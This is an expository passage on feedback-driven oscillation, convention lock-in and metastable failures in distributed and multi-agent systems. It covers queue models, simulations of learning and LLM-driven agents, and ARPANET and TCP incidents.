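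The example's payoffs allow longer patterns, because the advantage of resource 1 first rises and then falls as more agents use it. With σ = 0.25 and nobody using resource 1, both resources yield 4, so the agents split evenly. At an even split, resource 1 yields 6.2 and resource 2 yields 5.5, so 97% of the agents choose resource 1. The crowding then reduces its yield to 5.8, against 6.9 for resource 2, and nearly all the agents leave. With other delays the movement can be chaotic, meaning that it never repeats exactly and that a tiny difference at the start eventually leads to a completely different course. Youssefmir and Huberman show a chaotic phase in a run where nearly all agents use information 5 time units old.

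Other researchers saw the same oscillations in more realistic simulations of a future air-traffic management system, so they do not seem to be an artefact of a very simple model. Routers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, had already shifted traffic back and forth between routes in much the same way.

### Diversity as a remedy

In 1991 Hogg and Huberman proposed controlling the oscillations by letting agents choose how they use information as well as which resource they use. An agent's strategy might be to use reports of a certain age or to favour one resource slightly. Every so often an agent reconsiders its strategy, choosing each option with a probability equal to the share of the total payoff that the option's current users receive. Strategies with high payoffs therefore spread, although no agent knows in advance which are good.

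Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate this with 100 strategies whose delays range evenly from 5 to 45 time units. At the start, 99% of the agents use the shortest delay, and resource use is chaotic. It settles as the other strategies spread, all of which rely on older information than the original one.

Older information can help because the movements of agents with different delays partly cancel out. If the load swings with a period of 20 time units, agents with a delay of 5 and agents with a delay of 15 see opposite halves of the cycle, so one group moves to a resource as the other leaves it. Incentives also favor this variety, since an agent out of step with the crowd finds the emptier resource and earns more.

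The equations describe averages over a very large population. Youssefmir and Huberman also simulated 5,000 individual agents with the same payoffs and strategies. Usage stayed near the predicted equilibrium most of the time, but sudden bursts of oscillation interrupted it. At equilibrium the load hardly changes, so a report 5 units old and one 45 units old contain the same information, and every strategy earns about the same. Payoffs then no longer keep the mix of strategies stable, and it drifts at random as agents keep switching. Eventually it reaches a mix that cannot hold the load steady. The oscillations return, payoffs differ again, and the agents move back to a stable mix, usually a different one.

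In runs with 2,000 agents and delays of 0, 3 and 5, the bursts were rarer when agents switched strategies at a rate of 0.01 rather than 0.2, but the system took longer to recover from each. Bursts also appeared when all agents had the same delay of 10 and differed only in how much they favoured one resource. So the remedy works on average, but long periods of calm weaken it by removing the pressure that maintains the diversity.

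*Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments* (Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues, 2004) extended the model to any number of agents and resources and proposed smoothing instead. With an exponential filter, an agent's estimate moves only partway towards each new report, which lowers the gain. They obtained a stable response with the filter, and also by averaging each resource's payoffs over the agents that share it.

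### Rejecting requests at random

Remedies like these require someone to control how the agents make decisions. In *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008) consider this a fundamental flaw in an open system, where the agents belong to many owners who may not adopt the recommended strategy. In their own remedy, each resource rejects new requests at random, with a probability proportional to its current load, and a rejected agent tries the other resource. The busier resource rejects a larger share of requests, so requests shift towards the emptier one whatever the agents believe about the loads.

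They tested this with 20 agents and two resources. In a checkout scenario, agents join the queue they believe is shorter, and each task and each message takes 20 time units. In a cinema scenario, each resource has 15 seats, valued from 15 down to 1, so late arrivals get poor seats, and each task takes 160 time units. The agents' information was current, 50 time units old, or 100 time units old.

Rejecting requests does harm when there is no oscillation to fix, so Klein and colleagues also tried a selective version. Each resource records its load every 20 time units and uses Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves, to look for a strong rhythm in the last 30 readings. It starts rejecting requests only if it finds one. Changes in total demand could also cause a rhythm, but they make both resources busy at the same time, whereas delay makes one busy while the other is idle.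 The resources can compare their records to tell the two cases apart. The table gives the averages over 100 runs.

| Scenario and measure | Delay | No remedy | Random rejection | Selective rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout: completion time | 0 | 160 ± 4 | 160 ± 6 | 160 ± 4 |
| Checkout: completion time | 100 | 167 ± 8 | 161 ± 6 | 161 ± 6 |
| Cinema: seat quality | 0 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
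| Cinema: seat quality | 100 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Cinema: requests completed | 0 | 331 | 303 | 327 |
| Cinema: requests completed | 100 | 331 | 300 | 305 |

In the checkout scenario, the long delay raised the average completion time by only about 4% but doubled the spread. A queue stores work, so a server that is about to lose its customers still has a backlog to process. The cinema has no queue, and average quality fell by a fifth. Random rejection restored the quality but reduced the number of completed requests by 9%. Multiplying quality by completed requests gives a rough measure of total value, which rose by 14% with the long delay and fell by 8% without any delay. The selective version keeps most of the gain and avoids most of the loss.

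Agents had to resend a third of their requests in the checkout scenario and about two thirds in the cinema with the long delay. That is tolerable if handling a rejection takes little work compared with the task, as in these simulations, but it could be harmful where extra messages are themselves the problem. Klein and colleagues tested only two resources and chose the threshold for detecting a rhythm by trial and error.

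### Agents under a slow regulator

Delay can also enter through an institution that reacts to the agents. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models agents that gain from radical behaviour and a regulator that punishes it based on old observations. In a simplified version with continuous time, the population settles if bΔ is less than π/2, where Δ is the regulator's delay and b is the gain. The gain rises with the size of the punishment and with how sharply the regulator's response changes near the equilibrium, and it is larger when the population is mixed. For long delays, this condition is nearly the same as the one for the step-by-step rule. Itkin proves that beyond this limit the population goes into cycles of bounded size, which grow gradually from zero as the delay increases.

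The main experiment simulates 240 agents in six loosely connected communities of 40. At each of 500 steps, every agent behaves in a loyal, moderate or radical way. Radical behaviour pays most but also costs most if the regulator punishes it, and the chance of punishment depends on how active the population was Δ steps earlier. Itkin compared three kinds of agent, with 50 runs for each kind at each delay:

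- Fixed-policy agents choose at random with constant probabilities and ignore the regulator.
- Reactive agents follow a threshold rule without memory, and become more radical as soon as the regulator's alarm is low.
- Q-learning agents, which use a standard trial-and-error method, keep a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each of 36 situations. They usually take the action with the best estimate and try a random one 8% of the time.

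| Regulator's delay (steps) | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The percentages are the share of runs that "ran away", meaning that more than 40% of the agents were radical at some moment in the run's second half. The term exaggerates what happened, since the average radical share in these periods never exceeded 30%. The reactive agents' behavior changed abruptly between a delay of two steps, where 90% of runs were stable, and a delay of three, where 62% ran away.

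Delay could not have destabilised the fixed-policy agents, because they don't respond to the regulator and so there is no feedback loop. They also cannot adapt. Comparing the reactive and Q-learning agents, Itkin concludes that learning protects agents because their estimates still reflect past punishment. The experiment is consistent with this but does not isolate the effect of that memory, because the Q-learning agents also act at random some of the time and take account of their neighbours, and either could weaken a synchronised swing. With no delay, the Q-learning agents were less stable than the reactive agents, and only about 42% of their runs counted as stable.

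The ranking stayed the same on a denser network and at other cut-offs between 30% and 50%, but the rates changed considerably. At a delay of 20, for example, 100% of the reactive runs passed a 30% cut-off and 64% passed a 50% one. Itkin tested only one reactive rule, so the 96% is weak evidence about reactive agents in general.

When Itkin let the regulator use the same delayed information to learn how hard to punish, runaway runs fell from 32% to 20%, but oscillating runs rose from 32% to 40%. With 50 runs per condition, the fall in runaway runs could be due to chance. A more gradual response had a clearer effect. At a delay of 15 steps, runaway runs among Q-learning agents fell from 64% with the sharpest response tested to 16% with the gentlest.

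### Whether better information or cleverer agents help

Better information helps a single decision-maker, and it also helps a group if it arrives without delay. In the Huberman-Hogg model, agents with perfect and immediate knowledge quickly reach a state where both resources offer the same payoff. Problems arise when the information is accurate but old, or when it leads agents to act alike when they would otherwise have acted differently.

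Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found that the same travel-time reports had both harmful and helpful effects. Fifty agents chose each day between two identical roads, which take 60 minutes each when traffic is evenly split and up to 100 when everyone picks the same one. Among simple learning agents, which favour the road with the lower estimated travel time, daily reports of both travel times changed the typical split from about 56/44 to 94/6, and the crowd swung from one road to the other. Without reports, each agent learned only from the roads it had taken, so their estimates probably differed, whereas the reports gave them all the same figures.

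Agents driven by a GPT model did the opposite. With only their own travel history, 96% of them chose the road that had been less crowded the day before, and trips averaged 96 minutes. With the reports, only 69% did, and trips averaged 71 minutes. The extra information helped because it happened to weaken the agents' response to the previous day's crowding. More information can also strengthen that response. When a tip naming the less crowded road replaced the figures, trips averaged 64 minutes, but adding the figures to the tip raised the average to 80 minutes and brought the oscillation back.

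An agent could try to allow for what the others will do. This works for a single controller, which can keep a list of the corrections it has ordered and subtract those that the reports don't show yet. But a hundred separate agents each know only their own moves and have to guess the others'. If they all guess the same way, they crowd somewhere else. When Ezaki and colleagues added a warning that many drivers would follow the tip, about 96% of the GPT agents stayed on the crowded road, and the average trip took 95 minutes. The oscillation had almost stopped, but an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched.

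Information that synchronises agents may also be too valuable to withhold. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to complete on either of two servers, one with room for six jobs per round and the other for two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 went to the larger server, the ten it rejected all went to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all went back. They finished sooner when the counts were hidden. In another test, a failed server recovered while the status report still listed it as down, and the counts were how agents learned that someone had used it successfully. Hiding the counts in that test raised one model's share of missed deadlines from 20% to 74%.

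*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) argues that the value of sophistication depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents built from small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Agents that had different models and learned from rewards overloaded the resource more often than coin-flipping agents when it had room for fewer than about half of them, and less often when it had room for more. Johnson gave the coin-flipping agents an advantage by setting their probability of using the resource to the exact ratio of capacity to population, a figure the sophisticated agents never saw. The result therefore shows how well independent choices work when someone has supplied the right probability, and is weaker evidence that intelligence itself does harm.

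For language models, even the wording of a report can change the effective gain. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, agents moved around a circle after reading a description of where the others were. Every group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse pattern when the rules pulled them together more strongly. An engineer who knows the delay in such a system can calculate the largest safe gain, but would have to measure the actual gain for each model and each form of report.

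## Mathematical models of lock-in

Agents choosing a file format or a side of the road to drive on do best by making the same choice as others, whereas agents in the oscillation models do best by avoiding the most popular choice. A convention is a choice that each agent makes because it expects the others to make it. A group can stay with a poor convention even when every member knows of a better one.

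Suppose 101 agents exchange files in an old format when a new one appears. In each exchange, both partners gain 3 if they both use the new format, 2 if they both use the old one, and 0 if their formats differ. If a share p of the other agents use the new format, an agent gains an average of 3p per exchange with the new format and 2(1 − p) with the old one. Switching to the new format is better only if 3p is greater than 2(1 − p), that is, if p is above 0.4. When 40 of the other 100 agents use the new format, both formats give an average of 1.2, so an agent has no reason to switch. When 41 use it, the new format gives 1.23 and the old one 1.18, and each additional agent that switches to the new format widens this gap for the rest.

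If everyone starts with the old format, an agent that switches alone earns 0 instead of 2. The group therefore stays at 2 per exchange although 3 is available.

Keeping the old format is sometimes the right choice. A sceptical entry on lock-in hosted by FindLaw reserves the term for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching isn't expensive. If converting lowers each agent's payoff by 500, the extra 1 per exchange takes 500 exchanges to make up for the loss, so a group that expects only 300 more should keep the old format.

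### Increasing returns

Early accidents can decide which option a group gets stuck with. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Similarly, a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it (*Path Dependence*).

In a simple version of the model, users arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, in random order. Each user gets a payoff of 10 from the preferred technology or 5 from the other, plus 1 for each earlier user of the one chosen. Everyone picks their favourite until one technology leads by six users. That lead outweighs the preference of 5, so everyone who arrives later picks the leader. Before then, each arrival is equally likely to choose A or B, so one technology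 is certain to gain a six-user lead eventually, after 36 arrivals on average.

The winner may be the worse technology. Suppose each earlier user of B adds 2 to B's payoff instead of 1. If the first six arrivals all prefer A, which has a probability of 1 in 64, the next person who prefers B would get 11 from A and 10 from B. That person therefore chooses A, as does everyone afterwards. After 100 users, A gives a newcomer 105 or 110, depending on preference. B would have given 205 or 210 if the same 100 people had chosen it.

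Arthur concluded that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict such an outcome, and that standard taxes or subsidies cannot easily change it. In the example, a subsidy of just over 1 would have won over the seventh user, but after 100 users it would take more than 95. Expectations can make lock-in worse, since people may choose a technology because they expect it to win. In an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur called the process non-ergodic, meaning that small accidents do not always average out over time.

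The result depends on returns that keep growing. If users after the fourth added no value, the benefit could never outweigh a preference of 5, and both technologies would stay in use.

### How chance changes conventions

Users in Arthur's model never reconsider. In Peyton Young's model of adaptive play, agents face the same choice repeatedly, respond to a sample of what others did recently and occasionally make mistakes. A group could settle permanently on a convention if nobody made mistakes, but Bokrantz explains in an essay on the model that mistakes prevent this. Young therefore examined which conventions remain likely as the probability of a mistake approaches zero, and called them stochastically stable.

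A group of 11 agents choosing between the two file formats illustrates the idea. In each round, every agent picks the better reply to the whole group's previous split, but with probability 0.1 it picks the other format by mistake. The group leaves the old format if at least five agents make a mistake in the same round, because 5 out of 11 is above 40%. Leaving the new format takes at least seven mistakes in the same round. The probability per round is about 0.28% for leaving the old format and about 0.0023% for leaving the new one. The group therefore abandons the old format after about 360 rounds on average and the new one after about 43,500, so the new format is the better reply about 99% of the time.

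Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, found that drastically fewer outcomes last in the long run when agents keep making mistakes. In a large group with two options, the convention that takes more mistakes to leave lasts, and it may not have the highest payoff. Suppose an agent with the new format loses 3 in a mismatch, for example because the file gets corrupted. Switching to the new format is then worthwhile only if more than 62.5% of the agents use it, so the old format is more likely to last, even though everyone would be better off with the new one.

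The long-run outcome may also come too late to matter. With 101 agents and the same rate of mistakes, the group leaves the old format only after 41 simultaneous mistakes. At one round per second, the average wait is more than 40 million years. The wait can be considerably shorter when each agent observes only a small sample of choices, because a few mistakes can then mislead several agents. Deliberate action is faster still, because if 41 agents agree to switch and stick to it, the other 60 have a reason to follow. Researchers have looked for similar tipping points in groups of language models.

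### Overload that sustains itself

Lock-in can also occur when no agent is trying to match the others, because a system's attempts to recover create more work. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three states. A system in the stable state recovers from a temporary trigger without help. A system in the vulnerable state works normally, but a strong enough trigger can push it into the metastable state, where the failure sustains itself.

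In the opening example, the server can handle 1,000 requests a second, and resending doubles the load during an overload. If clients normally send fewer than 500 requests a second, the server is stable because it can handle the doubled load. Between 500 and 1,000 it is vulnerable, and the normal load of 800 is in this range, although nothing looks wrong on an ordinary day. After a crash, the load has to stay below 500 until the backlog clears.

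Recovery slows near the boundary. With 400 new requests a second, 800 arrive in total and the server can reduce its backlog by 200 a second, so it takes 50 seconds to remove 10,000 requests. With 490 new requests a second, removing the same backlog takes more than eight minutes. Alvaro (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, likewise reports that recovery times rise sharply as a system's parameters approach metastable behaviour. Slow recovery from small disturbances could therefore be a warning sign. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine queueing theory, simulation and emulation of a service to predict when the service becomes vulnerable.

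Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. The loop often comes from a feature added for efficiency or reliability. Brooker's example, in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, is resending, which reduces the everyday error rate, so a team watching this rate may conclude that more resending is better. But if clients of the example server resent each late request twice, the vulnerable range would start at 333 requests a second instead of 500.

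Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, says that staying out of the vulnerable range is sometimes impossible. Where it is possible, it can be expensive. The example server would need 60% more capacity to carry 800 requests a second safely, and the extra capacity would be idle most of the time.

### A retry storm, round by round

Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, reduce this kind of failure to a few equations. Their model ignores what requests contain and follows only how many are in each queue. In their main example, the server handles up to 3 requests per round and its queue holds at most 10. If more than 4 requests are waiting, clients start to resend, with at most 3 resent requests per round. The two central equations are:

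wait(t) = in(t−1) + max(0, wait(t−1) − 3) + resent(t−1), limited to 10

resent(t) = wait(t−1) − 4, limited to the range 0 to 3

Here in(t−1) is the number of new requests. The table compares a burst that leaves 10 requests waiting with one that leaves 9. No new requests arrive in either run.

| Round | Waiting, start at 10 | Resent | Waiting, start at 9 | Resent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
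| 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With 7 requests waiting, the server handles 3 and clients resend 3, so the queue returns to 7 every round, forever. With 6 waiting, clients resend only 2, so the queue starts to shrink. One extra request in the original burst can therefore turn a full recovery into a permanent failure. If the queue is stuck at 7 and clients also send one new request per round, a third of what the server can handle, the queue fills up within three rounds and then overflows by one request every round.

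Farahbakhsh and colleagues define metastability by comparing two copies of a system, one that starts empty and one that starts in the state being tested. That state must be reachable from the empty state. The state is weakly metastable if some infinite sequence of inputs, fed to both copies, makes their outputs differ infinitely often. It is strongly metastable if this remains true whatever finite input the system receives first. For example, a queue of 10 requests is strongly metastable because no input can remove requests.

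A queue of 4 is only weakly metastable. If 4 new requests arrive every other round, a queue that starts empty alternates between 4 and 1, and clients never resend. A queue that starts at 4 alternates between 5 and 2, with one resent request per cycle, so the server handles 5 requests every two rounds instead of 4. The extra work clears after three rounds without new requests.

Other systems in the paper fail in different ways. In one, a burst of six or more requests causes an extra spike of output every second round forever. In another, a particular sequence of two input sizes triggers the failure. Monitoring that looks only for large spikes or low output could miss either.

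### Why a feedback cycle is necessary but not sufficient

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a system in their model can be metastable only if some quantity depends, directly or indirectly, on its own earlier value. If no quantity does, we can repeatedly replace each quantity in the output equation with its own equation until only inputs remain. The process ends because there are no cycles, so the output depends only on inputs from the last k rounds, for some fixed k. Two copies of the system that receive identical input for k rounds must then produce identical output, which rules out metastability.

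A cycle alone is not enough to create a metastable state. In an ordinary queue without resending, the number of requests waiting depends on the number that waited before, but a queue of 10 with no new requests still empties, going from 10 to 7, 4, 1 and 0. A steady stream of new requests also cannot preserve a difference between two copies of the queue. Whenever one copy handles more requests than the other, the difference between their queues shrinks by the same number, so their outputs can differ only a limited number of times. Resending can prevent this because the longer queue also receives more requests.

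Because each queue has a size limit, a computer can check every state of a small model. It runs the two copies in parallel and looks for a repeating cycle in which their outputs differ. The retry storm model has at most 176 states and about 31,000 pairs of states, but each additional queue multiplies both numbers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are toy models. Deriving a reliable model from a working data centre remains an open problem.

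### Dijkstra's self-stabilising ring

Some systems provably cannot get stuck. Edsger Dijkstra introduced self-stabilisation in 1974 with protocols for a ring of machines in which exactly one machine at a time should have the right to act. If a fault gives several machines this right at once, the ring must return to a state where only one has it, although no machine can read the state of the whole ring.

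In a three-machine run of one of the protocols, machines A, B and C each hold a number from 0 to 2. B reads A's number, C reads B's, and A reads C's. B or C has the right to act when its number differs from the one it reads, and it acts by copying that number. A has the right to act when its number equals C's, and it acts by adding 1, or by returning to 0 if its number is 2. The machines act one at a time, and if several have the right, any of them may go first. At the start of this run, all three have the right to act.

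| Step | A | B | C | Machines with the right to act | Machine that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C | A |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | B, C | B |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | C | C |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A | A |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | B | B |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | C | C |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | A | A |

From step 2 onwards, exactly one machine has the right, and it passes round the ring from C to A to B and back to C. At least one machine always has it, because if neither B nor C does, all three numbers are equal and A can act. The number of rights never increases, because a machine that acts loses its own right and can give a new one only to the next machine. Extra rights disappear because A eventually takes a number that neither B nor C holds, and it cannot act again until this number has passed through B to C and all three numbers match.

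Dijkstra's guarantee holds for any starting numbers, so it covers any faults that change them, as long as the faults eventually stop. It doesn't hold if another system keeps changing the numbers in response to the ring's behavior.

### Stabilising parts in an unstable whole

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, a June 2026 preprint by several of the researchers behind the queue model, explains how parts that each recover reliably on their own can prevent one another from recovering. It separates the fault, a weakness in how the parts fit together, from the failure it may cause. The retry storm it describes has two parts, a server and a resender that acts for all the clients.

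| Term | Definition | In the retry storm |
|---|---|---|
| Potential function | A number that is zero exactly when a part is in a good state, and that the part's own actions never increase | For the server, the queued requests beyond what it can handle in one step; for the resender, the unanswered requests beyond a set number |
| Stabilising part | A part whose potential reaches zero and stays there while its surroundings meet some condition | The server needs arrivals to stay below its capacity; the resender needs more answers than new requests |
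| Compatible parts | Parts that share an environment in which each reaches zero once the parts that affect it are at zero | If clients stop sending, the server clears its queue and answers everything |
| Destabilising action | An action that can increase another part's potential, or fail to reduce it when it is positive, even in such an environment | The resender adds copies to the queue; the server answers copies of requests it has already answered |
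| Metastable fault | A cycle of parts in which each can take a destabilising action on the next | Resending lengthens the queue, and late answers cause more resending |

In Dijkstra's ring, the number of rights beyond the first is a potential function. It is zero when exactly one machine has the right, and no action increases it.

The server and the resender also have potential functions, but each needs the other to provide good conditions, and after a shock neither does. Suppose the server can handle 35 requests per step, clients send 30, and the resender sends a copy of each unanswered request every four steps. If 160 requests remain unanswered, the resender adds 40 copies per step, so 70 requests arrive per step. The server handles requests in order of arrival, so it reaches every original before its copies, and all the copies are useless. When this mixture reaches the front of the queue,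 about 20 of the 35 requests the server handles each step are copies and only 15 are originals. Clients still send 30 new requests each step, so the number of unanswered requests rises by about 15 per step, and the resender sends even more copies.

The server is reducing its queue as fast as it can, and the resender is repeating requests, which would normally get lost ones answered. Both are following their recovery rules correctly.

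A metastable failure is a run in which the environment remains compatible but some part's potential keeps returning to a positive value, or never reaches zero. Whether the fault leads to such a failure depends on the order in which the server handles requests. If it handles original requests before copies, it can answer all 30 new requests and use its remaining 5 units to reduce the backlog. Once every request has been answered, the copies stop. The cycle of possible destabilising actions still exists, but it no longer prevents recovery.

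Unlike the queue model, the 2026 version of the retry storm lets the system recover if clients stop sending for long enough, because each answer removes a request from the resender's list. In the queue model, clients resend according to the length of the queue, even if the server has already answered every original request, so the queue never drains. The 2026 version is more realistic for clients that stop resending when they get an answer, and it is consistent with operators' experience that shedding load can end a storm.

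The main theorem in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* is that a composition of compatible, stabilising parts can have a metastable failure only if it has a metastable fault. The proof supposes there is no cycle of destabilising actions. Some part must then have no neighbour that can destabilise it, because otherwise tracing the destabilising actions backwards would eventually return to a part already visited. This part's potential falls to zero, and it becomes part of the good environment for the rest. The remaining parts also contain no cycle, so another part settles next, and so on until every potential is zero.

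One step of the proof assumes that a potential which keeps falling will reach zero. This is true of whole-number potentials, such as the length of a queue, but the definition allows any non-negative number, and a potential that halves at each step never reaches zero. The theorem is therefore safest for whole-number potentials. It also requires that simultaneous actions have the same effect as the same actions carried out one after another in some order.

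Engineers can use the theorem to rule out metastable failures without exploring every joint state. They check pairs of connected parts for destabilising actions and then look for a cycle. But the check covers only the influences they include. In one incident described in the paper, an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, and a thermal manager put it to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. A model of only messages and queues would leave out this cycle because part of it depends on the server's temperature.

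### Disputes over novelty and scope

Brooker thinks that Bronson and colleagues overstate the novelty of metastable failures. He says that people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well, and that he had described part of the problem himself as bistability, where a system has two stable states. He also finds similar ideas about organisations in the work of Jens Rasmussen, who described how economic pressure moves systems towards the limits of acceptable performance. Brooker offers this as a practitioner's judgement rather than a review of the literature, but the older models support his general point. The file-format example has two stable states and a threshold between them, much like the retry storm. The more recent work adds definitions and tests for software. Bronson and colleagues described protection against unknown metastable failures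 as an open problem.

Researchers also disagree about whether metastability means only overload. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure as permanent overload with very low goodput, the rate at which a system completes useful work. Operators can measure this, and the definition fits failures in which clients keep resending requests. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* argues that such a definition describes symptoms and leaves out some cases, such as an incident at a gaming company in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

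The queue model's definition has the opposite weakness. It counts any output difference that can continue indefinitely, including the one extra request every two rounds, which few operators would call a failure. Potential functions avoid this by requiring someone to define a good state, but the result then depends on that definition. If either server could carry all 100 agents, an engineer who measures only overload would find nothing wrong with the two-server swing, but one who measures imbalance would notice it immediately.

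## Records of failure on the Internet

Engineers have seen oscillation and lock-in on the Internet and its forerunner, the ARPANET. They published detailed accounts of several cases, including the rules the machines followed and the repairs.

### The ARPANET collapse of 1980

On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET was unusable for several hours. Hardly any of its routers, called IMPs, could communicate reliably with one another. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) traced the failure to three versions of a single status message.

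Each IMP sent a status message at least once a minute, listing its neighbours and the delays on the lines to them. An IMP that received a new message passed it to all its neighbours, so the message usually reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. IMPs recognised new messages by their sequence numbers, which ran from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. Because of this, a number counted as newer than another if it was larger by at most 32 or smaller by more than 32. For example, 3 was newer than 60.

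Just before the collapse, IMP 50 was malfunctioning and its neighbour, IMP 29, was dropping bits, so ones in its memory turned into zeros. Rosen concluded that one of them had probably sent message 44 from IMP 50 again with its number corrupted to 40, and later to 8.

| Sequence number | In binary | Newer than | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 101100 | 40 | Larger by 4 |
| 40 | 101000 | 8 | Larger by exactly 32 |
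| 8 | 001000 | 44 | Smaller by 36 |

Every IMP therefore replaced 8 with 40, 40 with 44 and 44 with 8, and sent each version on to all its neighbours. The messages used most of the processor time and nearly all the memory for waiting messages. This left no room for the signals that test whether a line works, so the IMPs treated working lines as dead.

The collapse was a metastable failure, because the other IMPs kept circulating IMP 50's old messages even though it was off the network by then. Operators restarted several IMPs, but each failed again as soon as it reconnected and received the messages from its neighbours. Restarting all the IMPs at once would have ended the outage, but most were unstaffed, and the operators could control them only through the failed network. The operators worked out within an hour that they could fix the problem by making every IMP ignore messages from IMP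 50. Sending out such a change normally took minutes, but during the outage it could take three or four hours.

The network recovered, which confirmed that the circulating messages were sustaining the outage but did not show where they had come from. Rosen inferred the dropped bits from the binary numbers and from the fact that the messages were otherwise identical.

To prevent a repeat, the engineers planned to change "at most 32" to "less than 32". Under that rule, 40 would no longer be newer than 8, and every IMP would settle on 8. Rosen warned that related problems could still arise. Even under the stricter rule, if dropped bits turn 44 into 32 once and into 8 another time, then 44 is newer than 32, 32 is newer than 8, and 8 is newer than 44. The comparison worked only while all the numbers in circulation were close together. The designers had limited how often an IMP could create messages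 to keep the numbers close, but a hardware fault could still spread them apart, and the protocol was not self-stabilising.

### Traffic that swung between lines

From May 1979, each ARPANET router measured the average delay on each of its lines over ten seconds and reported it to the others. Every router then sent traffic along the path with the lowest total reported delay. Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, explain that this worked well in light traffic, when delay depended mostly on the length and speed of a line. In heavy traffic, delay depended mostly on queues, which changed as soon as the routers acted on the reports.

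In one example, two equal lines connect two regions, and heavy traffic swings between the lines as the 100 agents swung between two servers, so half the capacity between the regions is idle at any moment. The gain was very high because a busy line could have 20 times the routing cost of a quiet one of the same speed, and nothing limited how far that cost could change between reports.

In July 1987, engineers kept the method of choosing paths but changed the costs. On a common type of line, an idle line now had a cost of 30, and so counted as one hop. Several rules limited how this cost could change:

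- The cost stayed at 30 until the line was half full, and it could not exceed 90. A full line was therefore never worth a detour of more than two extra hops.
- The router averaged each new measurement with earlier ones.
- The cost could change by only a little more than half a hop per report, so it took about four reports to rise from 30 to 90.
- The router did not report changes much smaller than half a hop.
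- A line that came back into service started at its highest cost, so traffic returned to it gradually.

Khanna and Zinky estimated the effect from the ARPANET's layout and its peak traffic. When an average line was 75% full, the old method counted it as four hops, which drove away more than 90% of its traffic. The new method counted it as two hops and drove away less than 30%. This made the response far weaker but left the delay in the reports much the same, which is the change one would choose given the relation between delay and gain.

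| Peak hours | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Average path taken (hops) | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Average shortest possible path (hops) | 3.97 | 3.24 |

Delay fell by almost half even though traffic rose by 13%. The comparison is uncontrolled, however, and the August traffic had a shorter distance to travel. If delay had fallen only in proportion to the shortest possible path, it would still have been about 519 milliseconds. The new costs are the most likely reason for the rest of the improvement, especially since far fewer packets were lost to congestion as soon as engineers installed the new costs.

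The repair limited the swings but did not eliminate them. Routers still all changed their paths at the same time, because packets could loop if routers used different link costs. The repair also no longer guaranteed the fastest path in light traffic, and it worked less well when a few large flows made up most of the traffic, since each flow had to move as a whole.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

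In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes how Jacobson and Mike Karels investigated this and similar collapses and traced much of the cause to TCP, the protocol that divides data into packets and resends any that the receiver does not acknowledge in time.

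A sender typically waited for twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet. This was long enough only while the network was less than about 30% full. Above that level, delays varied so much that senders also retransmitted packets that were still waiting in a queue, which set off a retry storm. New connections made this worse by sending a whole window of packets at once (the window is the maximum number of packets a sender may have unacknowledged). A router could receive eight packets at 200 times the speed of the line it had to forward them on.

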